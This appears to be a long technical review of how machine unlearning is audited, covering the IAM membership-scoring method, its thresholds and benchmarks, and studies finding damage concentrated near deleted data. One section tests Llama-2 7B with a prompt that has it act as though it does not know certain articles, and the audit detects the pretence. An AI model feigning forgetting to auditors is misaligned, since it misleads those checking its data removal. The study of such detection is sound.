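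In practice, the attacks that need less compute also tend to misclassify easy samples as members, because they use only shadow models that were not trained on the sample. Across 30,000 training images, 27.5% were so easy that 128 shadow models not trained on them gave the correct label an average confidence of at least 0.9. Another 20.8% were so hard that the average was below 0.1. On an easy forget sample, such an attack will falsely indicate under-unlearning. On an easy retained sample, it may miss over-unlearning, since the sample will still look like a member after the model has lost its particular fit to it.

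The more accurate attacks require new shadow models for each sample, so they would take especially large amounts of compute in an audit of over-unlearning, which has to cover the whole retain set.

Privacy attacks and unlearning audits also need different metrics. Privacy researchers often judge an attack by how many members it can identify with almost no false alarms, because exposing even a few members with certainty is a breach. An unlearning audit has to classify every sample correctly, including the doubtful ones, so researchers judge it by AUC over the full range of scores.

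### How the audit works

Their own audit, Interpolated Approximate Measurement (IAM), needs little training because one of the models it uses, the original model, already exists. The original model has fitted every training sample, so its output marks the fitted end of the scale. A shadow model trained on separate data marks the generalization end. IAM calculates the points between these ends and then locates the unlearned model among them.

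The calculation starts from the model's confidence $p$ in the correct label, which a double logarithm turns into a "response":

$$r = -\log(-\log p).$$

The transform turns confidences of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 2.25, 4.60 and 6.91. This spreads out the values near 1, where most of a model's training samples fall and raw confidences are hard to tell apart.

This stretching has no limit. As $p$ approaches 1 the response goes to infinity, so a trivial difference between two near-certain predictions can outweigh everything else. IAM therefore uses a bounded form,

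$$\tilde r = -\log\bigl(\varepsilon_1 - \log(p+\varepsilon_2)\bigr),$$

typically with $\varepsilon_1 = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 0.00001$. The same three confidences now become 2.16, 3.91 and 4.51, and no response can exceed about 4.61.

Wang and colleagues call the gap between the two forms negligible except at extreme confidences, but with $\varepsilon_1 = 0.01$ it is already 0.69 at a confidence of 0.99. The bounded form therefore changes the scale for most well-fitted samples. For example, IAM hardly changes when confidence falls from 0.9999 to 0.999, which probably helps in finding harmful damage.

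Next comes the interpolation. Write $\tilde r_{\text{shadow}}$ and $\tilde r_{\text{orig}}$ for the two models' responses to the same sample. With $m$ levels, the response at level $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{m-i}{m-1}\,\tilde r_{\text{shadow}} + \frac{i-1}{m-1}\,\tilde r_{\text{orig}}.$$

If the shadow model's response is 1, the original model's is 4, and there are five levels, the levels lie at 1, 1.75, 2.5, 3.25 and 4. IAM drops the last level because it is the same for every shadow model and so has no distribution to estimate.

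At each remaining level IAM fits a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians often use for extreme values such as a river's highest flood each year. Its two parameters follow directly from the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the responses at that level:

$$\beta_i = \frac{\sqrt6}{\pi}\,\sigma_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \mu_i - 0.577\,\beta_i .$$

If $r'$ is the unlearned model's response, the probability that it exceeds a response drawn from level $i$ is

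$$q_i = \exp\!\left(-e^{-(r'-\alpha_i)/\beta_i}\right).$$

For a level with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, for instance, a response of 3.5 gives $q_i \approx 0.92$.

The membership score is a weighted average of these probabilities, in which higher levels count for more:

$$\hat s = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m-1} i\,q_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{m-1} i}.$$

Suppose that with five levels the probabilities are 0.99, 0.95, 0.70 and 0.20. The unlearned model's response is then well above what generalization would produce, but it falls short of most responses at level 4, near the fitted end. With weights of 1 to 4 the score is

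$$\frac{1(0.99)+2(0.95)+3(0.70)+4(0.20)}{1+2+3+4} = \frac{5.79}{10} \approx 0.58 .$$

The weights give the lowest level less influence because it is a poor guide. A sample that the model has completely forgotten still has roughly an even chance of exceeding a typical shadow response, so $q_1$ may be 0.5 when every other probability is zero. A plain average of the four probabilities would give this sample 0.125, whereas the weighted average gives 0.05. The experiments used 100 levels, which makes the effect of the lowest level tiny and requires no further training.

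### One shadow model instead of many

A single shadow model gives only one response per sample, so IAM cannot calculate each sample's standard deviation across models. It estimates that deviation from the spread of the model's responses across all samples, a shortcut that Wang and colleagues summarise in their conference slides as "cross-example variance ≈ cross-model variance".

Their justification is that bounded responses also have bounded variance. By Popoviciu's inequality, the variance of a quantity that stays between $M_1$ and $M_2$ is at most $(M_2-M_1)^2/4$, and this limit applies equally to variation across samples and across models. With the usual settings, responses range from about −2.4 to 4.6, so the limit on the standard deviation is about 3.5, half the full range. The two variances can both stay under this limit without being close to each other, so the case for the shortcut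 is mainly empirical.

It also assigns the same spread to common and rare samples, even though shadow models may vary little on common samples and widely on rare ones. That could distort the scores of the rare samples that most need an individual audit. The accompanying code archive, *Unlearning_Inference_IAM* (2025), allows one shadow model for a quick test but recommends ten so that the average is reliable.

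### Testing IAM on known answers

The first validation used exact unlearning, where the right answers are certain. Wang and colleagues removed 500 random samples and retrained without them, repeating this for ten different sets. They then checked whether IAM scored retained samples higher than removed ones. They compared IAM mainly with LiRA, the attack U-LiRA builds on, and RMIA, a newer attack that compares each sample with others from the population. Every method in the table had access to one shadow model and the original model. CINIC-10 extends CIFAR-10 with pictures from a larger collection, and Purchase consists of shopping records.

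| Dataset | IAM, AUC (%) | LiRA, AUC (%) | RMIA, AUC (%) | IAM, rank correlation | LiRA, rank correlation | RMIA, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 90.87 | 87.92 | 87.41 | 0.713 | 0.637 | 0.405 |
| CINIC-10 | 71.04 | 68.51 | 67.20 | 0.647 | 0.452 | −0.075 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.10 | 63.41 | 64.06 | 0.480 | 0.247 | −0.359 |
| Purchase | 60.45 | 54.38 | 57.23 | 0.259 | 0.194 | 0.207 |

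IAM has the highest AUC on all four datasets, but its score is still weak evidence about any single image. Its AUC on CIFAR-10 is 67.10%, which means it ranks a random retained image and a random removed one in the wrong order about a third of the time.

Much of the error is probably unavoidable, because a model that generalizes well treats many images the same way whether or not it trained on them. The models classified 94% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly but only 72% of CIFAR-100 test images. In a separate privacy experiment with 254 shadow models, all three methods reached about 72% on CIFAR-10, within 0.11 points of each other. IAM does nearly as well with much less computation.

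IAM is weaker than RMIA when very few false alarms are allowed. In the same experiment on CIFAR-100, with false alarms limited to one in 10,000, IAM identified 6.63% of the members and RMIA identified 12.03%. An auditor who wants a short list of near-certain cases might do better with RMIA, given enough computing power to train that many shadow models.

Replacing the Gumbel curve and its transform with a normal curve and the more usual logit scaling lowered IAM's AUC on CIFAR-100 from 91.21% to 87.99%, and scoring by the raw loss gave only 81.31%. IAM also works with a mismatched shadow model. With one trained on CINIC-10, its AUC on CIFAR-10 fell by about two points, to 64.78%. Its results on CIFAR-100 remained stable even with shadow models of a different design that classified only about half of the images correctly. An organisation could therefore reuse an old shadow model instead of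 training a new one.

### Making partly unlearned models

The rank correlations in the table come from a harder test, which needed models with a known degree of forgetting. Nobody has such models, so Wang and colleagues approximated them by training models on the data instead of unlearning it. They took ten shadow models that had never seen the training set and trained them on it until they matched the original model's accuracy, which typically took more than 100 passes. They saved 20 checkpoints at equal intervals from each run, which gave them 200 stand-ins for partly unlearned models. At checkpoint $i$, they gave every training sample a true score of $i/20$.

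They then compared the true scores with IAM's estimates using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and around 0 when they are unrelated. IAM reached 0.713 on CIFAR-100 and 0.480 on CIFAR-10, higher than both competitors. RMIA's correlation on CIFAR-10 was negative, although its AUC there was slightly better than LiRA's, so success at the yes-or-no task apparently does not carry over to measuring partial change. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor correlations to long-tailed scores, which have a few unusually high values and change little across the stages in between.

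This test gives every sample in a checkpoint the same true score, so the correlation can only show whether IAM's scores rise as training proceeds. It cannot show whether IAM would detect over-unlearning in 50 damaged images when the model still fits the other 29,950. The labels are also crude, since a network learns easy pictures in the first few passes and hard ones much later, and this may explain some of the gap between 0.480 and 1. A model that is still learning may also differ from one that gradient ascent has disturbed, even if the two have the same average confidence.

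### A language model that pretends to forget

Wang and colleagues also applied IAM to the language model Llama-2 7B. They fine-tuned it on BBC news articles published after its original training and randomly selected 33.7% of them for removal. The shadow model was CroissantLLM, a smaller model with a different design and different training data.

Language models are trained with few passes over their data, so they seldom give high confidence even to training texts, and the difficult cases lie near 0. IAM has its finest resolution near 1, so for language models it replaces $p$ with $1-p$ before the transform and subtracts the final score from 1. With this change, IAM achieved an AUC of 93.55%, against 92.99% for LiRA and 92.78% for RMIA, and a rank correlation of 0.509, against 0.425 for LiRA and 0.508 for RMIA. Its lead over the better competitor is very small on both measures.

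Another experiment left the parameters unchanged and only put text in front of each passage. One version instructed the model to act as though it did not know the news articles, and another added a garbled copy of the passage. IAM correctly showed that the model had not forgotten the passages, giving them average scores of 0.90 and 0.91, compared with 0.33 after genuine retraining.

The retained passages are the better test for false alarms about over-unlearning. Their average IAM score was 0.88 with either kind of added text and 0.84 after retraining. LiRA's average fell from 0.25 to 0.06 or 0.07, and RMIA's fell from 0.44 to 0.24. An auditor could have mistaken these drops for damage, although the model's parameters had not changed. The comparison is loose because the LiRA and RMIA scores had to be rescaled to fit between 0 and 1.

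All these tests judge a sample by the model's outputs. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) object to this approach in *SMI*. They argue that a failed membership attack does not prove forgetting, because unlearned samples occupy different positions in the model's internal feature space from samples it never saw. Their argument concerns forgotten data, but a similar doubt applies to retained data. The model's confidence on a retained photograph, and so the photograph's IAM score, may stay the same while the features behind the answer change. Whether that counts as damage depends on whether anyone uses those features, for example by fine-tuning the model for another task.

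### Seven methods on class deletion

With IAM in hand, Wang and colleagues tested seven approximate methods on requests to delete a whole class. Besides fine-tuning and gradient ascent they included:

- Fisher forgetting, which adds noise to the parameters according to their estimated importance for the retained data;
- L-codec, which estimates a curvature-based update for a selected subset of parameters;
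- Boundary unlearning, which shifts the borders that the model draws between classes;
- Forsaken, which learns a mask that suppresses the model's memory of the forget samples;
- SSD, short for selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks parameters that matter much more to the forget set than to the training data as a whole.

They deleted ten classes in turn and repeated each deletion with ten random seeds, for 100 runs per method. The table shows the average membership scores, with their threshold for over-unlearning in the last row.

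| Method | CIFAR-100, forgotten | CIFAR-100, retained | CINIC-10, retained | CIFAR-10, retained | Purchase, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| L-codec | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Boundary | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Forsaken | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
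| SSD | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Fisher | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Threshold $\delta_2$ | – | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

On CIFAR-100, only L-codec falls below the threshold: its retained samples average 0.71, compared with 0.81 after retraining. Five of the seven methods leave the deleted class far above the 0.1 limit for under-unlearning. The paper concludes that over-unlearning is generally less severe than under-unlearning.

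The group averages support this. Across the four datasets, the average for retained data is below its threshold in three of the 28 combinations of method and dataset, while the average for forgotten data is above its threshold in 14. The main exception is L-codec on Purchase, where retained records average 0.35, compared with 0.62 for retraining. The class it was supposed to delete averages 0.54, so the model fits those records more closely than the ones it should have kept.

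### Why even retraining scores below 1

By definition, a retained sample should score 1, but retained samples average between 0.62 and 0.81 on the retrained models. Most of the shortfall probably comes from how IAM calculates the score, since retraining has not damaged these samples in any ordinary sense.

Consider what happens if an auditor applies IAM to the original model itself, as though an unlearning method had changed nothing. Let several shadow models' responses to a sample have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let the original model's response be $r$. At a level that lies a fraction $t$ of the way towards the original model, the interpolated responses have mean $(1-t)\mu + t r$ and standard deviation $(1-t)\sigma$. The original response is then

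$$\frac{r-\bigl[(1-t)\mu+t r\bigr]}{(1-t)\,\sigma} = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

standard deviations above the mean, whatever the level. All the probabilities $q_i$ are therefore equal, and so is the final score. If the original model's response is two standard deviations above the shadow models' mean, an untouched sample scores 0.96. At one standard deviation it scores 0.86, and if there is no gap it scores only 0.57. With a single shadow model the borrowed spread changes the figures, but the levels closest to the original model still give probabilities well below 1.

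The retrained models follow this pattern, with their average scores on retained samples falling from 0.81 to 0.72, 0.65 and 0.62 as test accuracy rises from 72% on CIFAR-100 to 86%, 94% and 95% on the other datasets. The better a model generalizes, the closer the shadow models come to the original, and the lower an undamaged sample scores. A score of 0.65 is therefore normal on CIFAR-10 but would suggest damage on CIFAR-100. For an easy sample, the two ends of the scale are almost the same, so an auditor can learn very little from its score.

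Wang and colleagues were aware that generalization affects the scores, and adjusted the threshold for it:

$$\delta_2 = C - \text{test accuracy}.$$

They tried seven values of $C$ between 1.0 and 2.0 and chose 1.5 because it best separated over-unlearning from proper unlearning when they checked it against retrained models. They leave a theoretical basis for the rule to future work.

The verdicts depend heavily on the choice of $C$. With $C=1.4$, the CIFAR-100 threshold would be 0.68 and L-codec would pass. With $C=1.6$, it would be 0.88 and even retraining would fail. On CINIC-10, fine-tuning, Boundary, SSD and Fisher all average 0.65, just above the threshold of 0.64, so raising $C$ from 1.5 to 1.52 would make all four fail. Relative to retraining, the rule is also stricter on CIFAR-100, where the threshold lies 0.03 below the retrained average, than on CINIC-10, where it lies 0.08 below.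 Those four methods lose 0.07 relative to retraining on CINIC-10 and pass, but the same loss on CIFAR-100 would have counted as over-unlearning. A direct comparison with the retrained model would avoid this, but requires deciding whether the retrained model or the original one is the proper reference.

### Averages of sample-level scores

IAM scores each sample individually, but the benchmark reports only group averages, so it has the weakness that Wang and colleagues identified in aggregate evaluations. With 20,000 images set aside for the shadow models, CIFAR-100 had 30,000 training images, or about 300 per class. Deleting one class leaves about 29,700. If unlearning destroyed the model's fit to one neighbouring class, so that the scores of all 300 images fell from 0.81 to 0, the retained average would fall by only 0.008. The table would show a change from 0.81 to 0.80, the same as the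 difference between retraining and gradient ascent.

The forget set is much smaller than the retained set, and the method targets every sample in it, so a failure there shows up clearly in the average. This makes the benchmark far more sensitive to under-unlearning than to concentrated over-unlearning, which could explain some of the apparent difference in severity. The results are good evidence that most of these methods do not cause widespread damage to retained data, but they do not show how badly the worst-hit retained samples were affected.

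The reported standard deviation might have helped, but the paper describes it in two incompatible ways. In describing the benchmark, the paper says it averaged the scores within each run and then took the mean and standard deviation across the 100 runs. Yet in discussing L-codec on CINIC-10, where the mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.22, it infers that up to half of L-codec's predictions for retained samples could fall below the threshold. That inference only makes sense if the standard deviation is across samples.

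The second reading fits the size of the numbers better. Retrained models have a standard deviation of 0.16 on CIFAR-100's retained data. An average over almost 30,000 images should barely change between retraining runs, while individual images could easily differ by that much. Another researcher could probably settle the question using the logs behind the tables, which are in the code archive *Unlearning_Inference_IAM*.

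The meaning of the L-codec result depends on whether the reported spread is across samples or across runs. Its retained scores on CIFAR-100 have a standard deviation of 0.33, twice that of retraining. A uniform drop of 0.10 would have left the spread unchanged. But if one in eight samples fell to 0 and the rest kept their scores from retraining, the mean would be 0.71 and the standard deviation about 0.31, close to the reported figures. If the spread is across samples, this would be a severe case of sample-level over-unlearning. If it is across runs, L-codec may have ruined the whole model in a minority of runs and done little harm in the others.

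Wang and colleagues suggest that an auditor could compare each sample's score with the 0.78 threshold for a more detailed analysis. If the standard deviation of 0.16 describes variation across samples, and scores are roughly normally distributed around the mean of 0.81, about 43% of the retained samples in a properly retrained CIFAR-100 model would fall below the threshold and be reported as over-unlearned. A threshold for individual samples would have to account for how each one normally scores after retraining, which requires several retrained models and loses much of IAM's computational advantage.

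Whole-class deletion is also a favourable setting for the retained data. They describe it as simpler than removing random samples or part of a class, because the forgotten and retained groups share no labels. When a request covers only some of the pictures in a class, the rest stay in the retain set, and many of them closely resemble the pictures to be removed. They used IAM on such requests only with exact retraining, and did not run the seven approximate methods.

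## Experiments showing that damage gathers near the deleted data, 2025 to 2026

Wang and colleagues averaged their scores over all retained samples, so their benchmark could have missed damage to a small group. In 2025 and 2026, several teams looked for such damage by grouping the retained samples by their similarity to the forget set and measuring each group separately. Most found the largest losses in samples close to the deleted data. However, the teams did not all compare the unlearned model with the same baseline, and the choice of baseline changes how much of the loss counts as damage.

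### Probing the edge of a deleted class

In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, Ha, Park and Yoon (2026, first posted in June 2025) studied requests to delete a whole class. They expected the damage to lie along the decision boundary, where the model's answer switches from one class to another. When the class "cat" is deleted, the model has to assign images it used to label "cat" to other classes, which moves the nearby boundaries. The retained images closest to those boundaries are the most likely to end up on the wrong side.

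Their measure, OU@ε, examines this region without using any retained data. The evaluator takes a forget image and changes its pixels slightly, by at most ε, in the direction that most raises the original model's loss. This pushes the image towards or just across the border. The evaluator then takes the original model's probabilities for the altered image, drops the forgotten class and rescales the others so that they sum to one. With $F$ for the forgotten classes and $p_c(x')$ for the original model's probability of class $c$ on the altered image $x'$, the target is

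$$\tilde p_c(x') = \frac{p_c(x')}{\sum_{k\notin F} p_k(x')}\quad\text{for } c\notin F,$$

and zero for the forgotten classes. The score is the average distance $D$ between this target and the unlearned model's probabilities $p^u$:

$$\mathrm{OU@}\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[D\bigl(\tilde p(x')\,\|\,p^u(x')\bigr)\bigr].$$

Suppose the original model gives an altered cat picture a 60% chance of being a cat, 30% a dog and 10% a deer. Without the cat class, the target is 75% dog and 25% deer. In their main results, Ha and colleagues measure the distance from the target with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to 0.69 with natural logarithms. An unlearned model that matches the target scores 0, and one that gives 25% dog and 75% deer scores 0.13.

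Ha and colleagues set ε to 0.03 in their main experiments. When they raised it, to as much as 0.5, the scores of the existing methods fell. They attribute this to the altered images moving past the border and deep into a retained class, where unlearning had changed the model less. That fits their expectation that the damage is greatest near the border.

However, the altered images are synthetic. A cat picture with slightly different pixels still looks like a cat to a person, and it has no correct label among the retained classes. A high score therefore shows that the model's outputs have changed near the cats, but not that the model now misclassifies any real dog images. It also can't identify which retained images were damaged. The score is most useful as a warning when someone has the model and the forget set but no longer has the retained data.

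To test the measure on real images, Ha and colleagues deleted one CIFAR-10 class and ranked the test images of the other nine classes by their distance from the forgotten class's average representation. The table gives percent accuracy for some of the methods. DELETE trains the model to match the original model's outputs with the forgotten class masked out. UNSC restricts its updates to directions that should have little effect on the retained classes. Boundary Shrink is a form of boundary unlearning.

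| Model | All retained classes | Nearest 10% | Nearest 5% | Nearest 2% | OU@ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98 | 77.56 | 71.78 | 57.78 | – |
| Retrained | 94.71 | 84.11 | 81.56 | 81.11 | 0.238 |
| UNSC | 93.92 | 79.56 | 77.33 | 75.56 | 0.158 |
| DELETE | 94.03 | 78.78 | 76.67 | 74.44 | 0.122 |
| SalUn | 89.09 | 73.22 | 69.33 | 63.89 | 0.166 |
| Random labels | 91.41 | 71.33 | 67.56 | 61.67 | 0.156 |
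| Boundary Shrink | 87.23 | 66.33 | 60.89 | 54.44 | 0.144 |
| Gradient ascent | 81.37 | 54.89 | 47.56 | 37.78 | 0.327 |

Losses relative to retraining are clearly larger near the deleted class. SalUn is 5.6 points below the retrained model on all the images and 17.2 points below on the 2% nearest that class. For DELETE, the gap grows from 0.7 to 6.7 points.

Compared with the original model, SalUn loses 4.9 points overall but gains 6.1 on the nearest 2%, the same images that it damaged by the first comparison. The original model does badly on these images, probably because it mistakes many of them for the class they resemble. Once that class is gone, the model can no longer make this mistake, and a retrained model gets 81% of them right.

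OU@ε takes the original model as its reference, so the retrained model itself scores worse than seven of the nine existing methods that Ha and colleagues tested. They accept this because their aim is to stop the model from recognising a class while preserving its other knowledge, and they say that retraining is not their standard. For anyone who does want to imitate retraining, OU@ε is a measure of change rather than damage. It also tracks accuracy on real images only loosely. Boundary Shrink has a slightly better score than UNSC, but its accuracy on the nearest images is 21 points lower.

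The table has two weaknesses as evidence about retained samples. Its images come from the test set, so the results measure how the model treats new pictures that resemble the deleted class, not the training samples it was supposed to keep. Ha and colleagues describe the figures as averages of three runs, but every figure for the nearest 2% corresponds to a whole number of images out of 180. Averages of three runs would usually include fractions, so these figures probably come from a single run.

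### Deleting half the couches

In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) trained ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-100 and then deleted half of the couch images. They measured performance directly on the retained training images and compared it with that of a retrained model. The loss relative to retraining was concentrated on samples resembling the forget set, which they call localized collateral forgetting.

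The table gives their results in percent, averaged over five runs. The overall gap is Fan and colleagues' average gap, and the couch gap is the average difference in accuracy from a retrained model across deleted, retained and test couches. AMUN fine-tunes the model on adversarial versions of the forget images. The last row is Dolgova and Stich's own method, which they designed to limit this kind of damage.

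| Method | All retained images | Retained couches | Deleted couches | Overall gap | Couch gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.9 | 99.7 | 47.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 94.1 | 95.2 | 79.0 | 21.2 | 15.0 |
| Random labels | 94.6 | 88.2 | 73.2 | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| AMUN | 94.3 | 87.0 | 67.4 | 13.0 | 12.4 |
| SalUn | 94.3 | 81.2 | 67.2 | 10.6 | 15.0 |
| Influence update | 99.6 | 74.6 | 70.6 | 6.6 | 21.9 |
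| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 7.7 | 24.3 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 99.4 | 97.4 | 53.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 |

The influence update loses 25 points of accuracy on the retained couches, which the retrained model classifies almost perfectly. It still looks very good by the usual measures, because it takes 30 seconds, compared with 26 minutes for retraining, and loses only 0.3 points of accuracy on the retained images as a whole.

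Both figures can be true because the group is small. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so 250 couches remain in a retain set of 49,750 images. A loss of 25 points on couches means about 63 fewer are classified correctly, which lowers accuracy on the whole retain set by only 0.13 points. The full loss of 0.3 points is about 150 images, so couches account for roughly two-fifths of the loss even though they make up half a percent of the retained data.

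The influence update has the second-smallest overall gap of the seven methods but the second-largest couch gap. Ranking the methods by retain accuracy is even more misleading. Among the six existing methods, the influence update does best on all retained images, gradient ascent comes second and fine-tuning comes last. On the retained couches, fine-tuning does best, and the influence update and gradient ascent come last.

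Fine-tuning is also the only existing method in the table that does not damage couches more than other images. It loses 4.5 points on the couches and 5.8 on the whole retain set. Unlike the others, it neither trains the model to give different answers on the forget images nor shifts the parameters to cancel their influence. It also forgets the least, since the model still classifies 79.0% of the deleted couches correctly.

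A retrained model gets 99.7% of the retained couches right but only 47.4% of the deleted ones. After the influence update the figures are 74.6% and 70.6%, and after gradient ascent the model does slightly worse on the retained couches than on the deleted ones. These methods have made the model worse at recognizing couches in general without removing what it learned from the deleted photographs in particular, so under-unlearning and over-unlearning occur within the same class.

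The damage also affects test images. The retrained model correctly classifies 49.6% of the couch test images and the model given the influence update 32.0%, although their accuracies on the full test set are within a point of each other.

The size of these losses depends partly on tuning. Dolgova and Stich chose the settings for each method without looking at the retrained model. They took the setting with the lowest accuracy on the deleted images, among those that kept accuracy above 70% on the retained images of the affected class and above 90% on all retained images. That rule favours aggressive settings, and gentler ones would have spared more of the couches. But with gentler settings, the model would also have recognised the deleted couches even more often, and under both of these methods it already recognised them far more often than after retraining.

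### Sorting by resemblance

Class labels are a crude measure of resemblance, since an armchair may look more like a couch than some couches do. Dolgova and Stich therefore also sorted images by their position in the original model's internal representation. Let $\bar h(x)$ be the vector that the network computes for image $x$ just before its final layer, scaled to length one, and let $\bar h_F$ be the average direction of the forget images. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them,

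$$s(x) = \langle \bar h(x), \bar h_F\rangle .$$

They divided the retained images into bins by this score. In each bin $B$ they measured how far accuracy fell below retraining, and did the same for confidence in the correct label:

$$\Delta_{\text{conf}}(B) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\bigl[p^{r}_y(x)-p^{u}_y(x)\bigr],$$

where $p^r_y$ and $p^u_y$ are the retrained and unlearned models' probabilities for the correct label $y$. The second measure also registers losses of confidence that accuracy hides.

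In the retain and test sets, both differences were small for images unlike the deleted couches and rose sharply among the most similar ones. The rise was steeper when Dolgova and Stich deleted 90% of the couches instead of half. After a single step of gradient ascent on the forget set, accuracy had already fallen most in the bins nearest to it.

In a simpler experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Dolgova and Stich used gradient ascent or random labels to make a model unlearn all the nines. The digits whose representations lay closest to the nines lost the most accuracy compared with a model retrained without them. The deleted and retained images shared no labels, so the damage followed the retained images' resemblance to the nines.

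These results are much closer to individual samples than retain accuracy is, but they are still averages over groups. When a bin loses 20 points of accuracy, the model may always get a fifth of the images wrong, or it may get many borderline images wrong in some runs and not in others. Particular samples are reliably damaged only in the first case, and the published figures do not show which case applies.

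### Other classes and another dataset

The damage also appeared when Dolgova and Stich repeated the experiment on five randomly selected classes. The table shows how many points of accuracy each method lost on the retained half of the class, relative to retraining. Its second column gives the retrained model's accuracy on the deleted half, in percent.

| Class | Retrained model on deleted half | Fine-tuning | Random labels | AMUN | SalUn | Influence update | Gradient ascent |
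|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couch | 47.4 | 4.5 | 11.4 | 12.6 | 18.5 | 25.0 | 33.1 |
| Shark | 54.9 | 10.6 | 14.8 | 17.8 | 19.4 | 32.7 | 43.2 |
| Oak tree | 61.1 | 8.9 | 28.2 | 19.7 | 22.4 | 98.9 | 34.5 |
| Hamster | 72.7 | 8.1 | 11.0 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 3.4 | 30.7 |
| Apple | 79.3 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 9.8 | 2.1 | 28.7 |
| Road | 86.1 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 12.1 | 2.0 | 27.8 |

Gradient ascent loses at least 27 points on every class, perhaps partly because of the 70% floor in the tuning rule. The influence update has an erratic effect, with accuracy falling to zero on the retained oak trees but barely changing on the retained apples, hamsters and roads. In those three cases it removed very little, since the model still recognised between 96% and 99% of the deleted images, well above the figures for retraining. A small loss on the neighbours may therefore mean only that a method removed little.

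Every method except fine-tuning did more damage to each of the first three classes than to any of the last three. The retrained model also does worst on the deleted images from the first three classes. A low figure in the second column means the model can learn little about one couch from other couches and has to memorize many of them, in Feldman's sense. Six classes are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that retained images are more easily damaged when the model depends on having memorized them.

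When 90% of the couch images were deleted, only 50 remained. The influence update classified 17.6% of them correctly, compared with 98.8% after retraining, a loss of about 41 images. It also lost 2.1 points on the whole retain set, or roughly 1,000 images. Nearly all the new errors were therefore on images of other things, but the damage was still concentrated on couches, because each one was far more likely to be newly misclassified than an image of anything else. Apart from Dolgova and Stich's own method, the influence update again had the smallest overall gap, but this time it had the largest couch gap.

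Dolgova and Stich also deleted nines from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, using a small vision transformer, a network with a very different design. After 90% of the nines were deleted, the model unlearned with SalUn scored 99.5% on the retained images overall but only 30.7% on the retained nines. The retrained model scored 100.0% on both. If the experiment used SVHN's standard training set, about 4,660 of its 73,000 digits are nines, and the misclassified nines among the retained images account for almost the entire half-point drop in overall accuracy.

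Results on the same dataset also depended on the settings. When half of the nines were to be deleted, gradient ascent and the influence update left the model's accuracy at 100.0% on deleted and retained nines alike. They caused no damage because they had not unlearned anything. Fine-tuning did reasonably well on CIFAR-100, but on SVHN it made some of the models collapse, and accuracy on the retained nines averaged 40.1% with a standard deviation of 48.9 points. This collapse was general, so it also showed in retain accuracy, which fell to 61.2%.

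### Forgetting one kind of fish

The 100 classes of CIFAR-100 fall into 20 broader groups of five, such as fish. In *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name only the group, then used unlearning to remove one class, aquarium fish. They reported accuracy separately for the other four kinds of fish, which they called the adjacent set, and for everything else, which they called the remote set.

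The table gives percentage accuracy on the training images. The last column is the average for the two retained groups, weighted by their sizes (2,000 and 47,500 images), which is what an ordinary evaluation would have reported. GDR adjusts the updates for forgetting and retaining when they conflict, while Munba treats the conflict as a bargaining problem.

| Method | Aquarium fish (forget) | Other fish (adjacent) | Everything else (remote) | All retained images |
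|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 76.67 | 99.47 | 99.47 | 99.5 |
| DELETE | 0.00 | 3.57 | 98.37 | 94.5 |
| GDR | 4.87 | 31.92 | 96.10 | 93.5 |
| Munba | 33.80 | 92.17 | 92.68 | 92.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 70.53 | 72.75 | 91.33 | 90.6 |
| SalUn | 3.20 | 52.27 | 86.35 | 85.0 |
| SCRUB | 4.47 | 58.65 | 82.67 | 81.7 |
| SSD | 37.40 | 43.75 | 76.02 | 74.7 |

After DELETE, the model recognises almost no fish, whereas after Munba it still recognises 92% of the other fish. DELETE nevertheless has the higher combined accuracy, so an evaluator who saw only the last column would prefer it.

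In one ablation experiment, Cheng and colleagues raised the model's loss on the aquarium fish, held its loss steady on the remote images, and left the other fish unconstrained. Accuracy stayed at 100.00% on the remote images but fell to 0.10% on the other fish, so protecting most of the retained data did not protect the part that resembled the forget set.

However, much of this damage comes from Cheng and colleagues' goal of making accuracy on the forget set as low as possible, which is stricter than matching a retrained model. A model retrained without aquarium fish still assigns 38.40% of them to the fish group, because it has learned about fish from the other four kinds. To reach zero, a method has to train the model not to classify aquarium fish as fish, which can be expected to reduce accuracy on sharks and trout too. The retrained model gets 99.98% of the other fish right, so the losses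 are damage by either standard, but some of the methods might have caused less of it with a less strict target.

SSD and Munba both forget about as much as retraining does, but they spread the damage differently. SSD keeps 43.75% of the other fish and 76.02% of the remote images, so its damage is concentrated on the other fish. Munba loses between seven and eight points on both groups. How concentrated the damage is therefore depends on the method as well as on how much it forgets.

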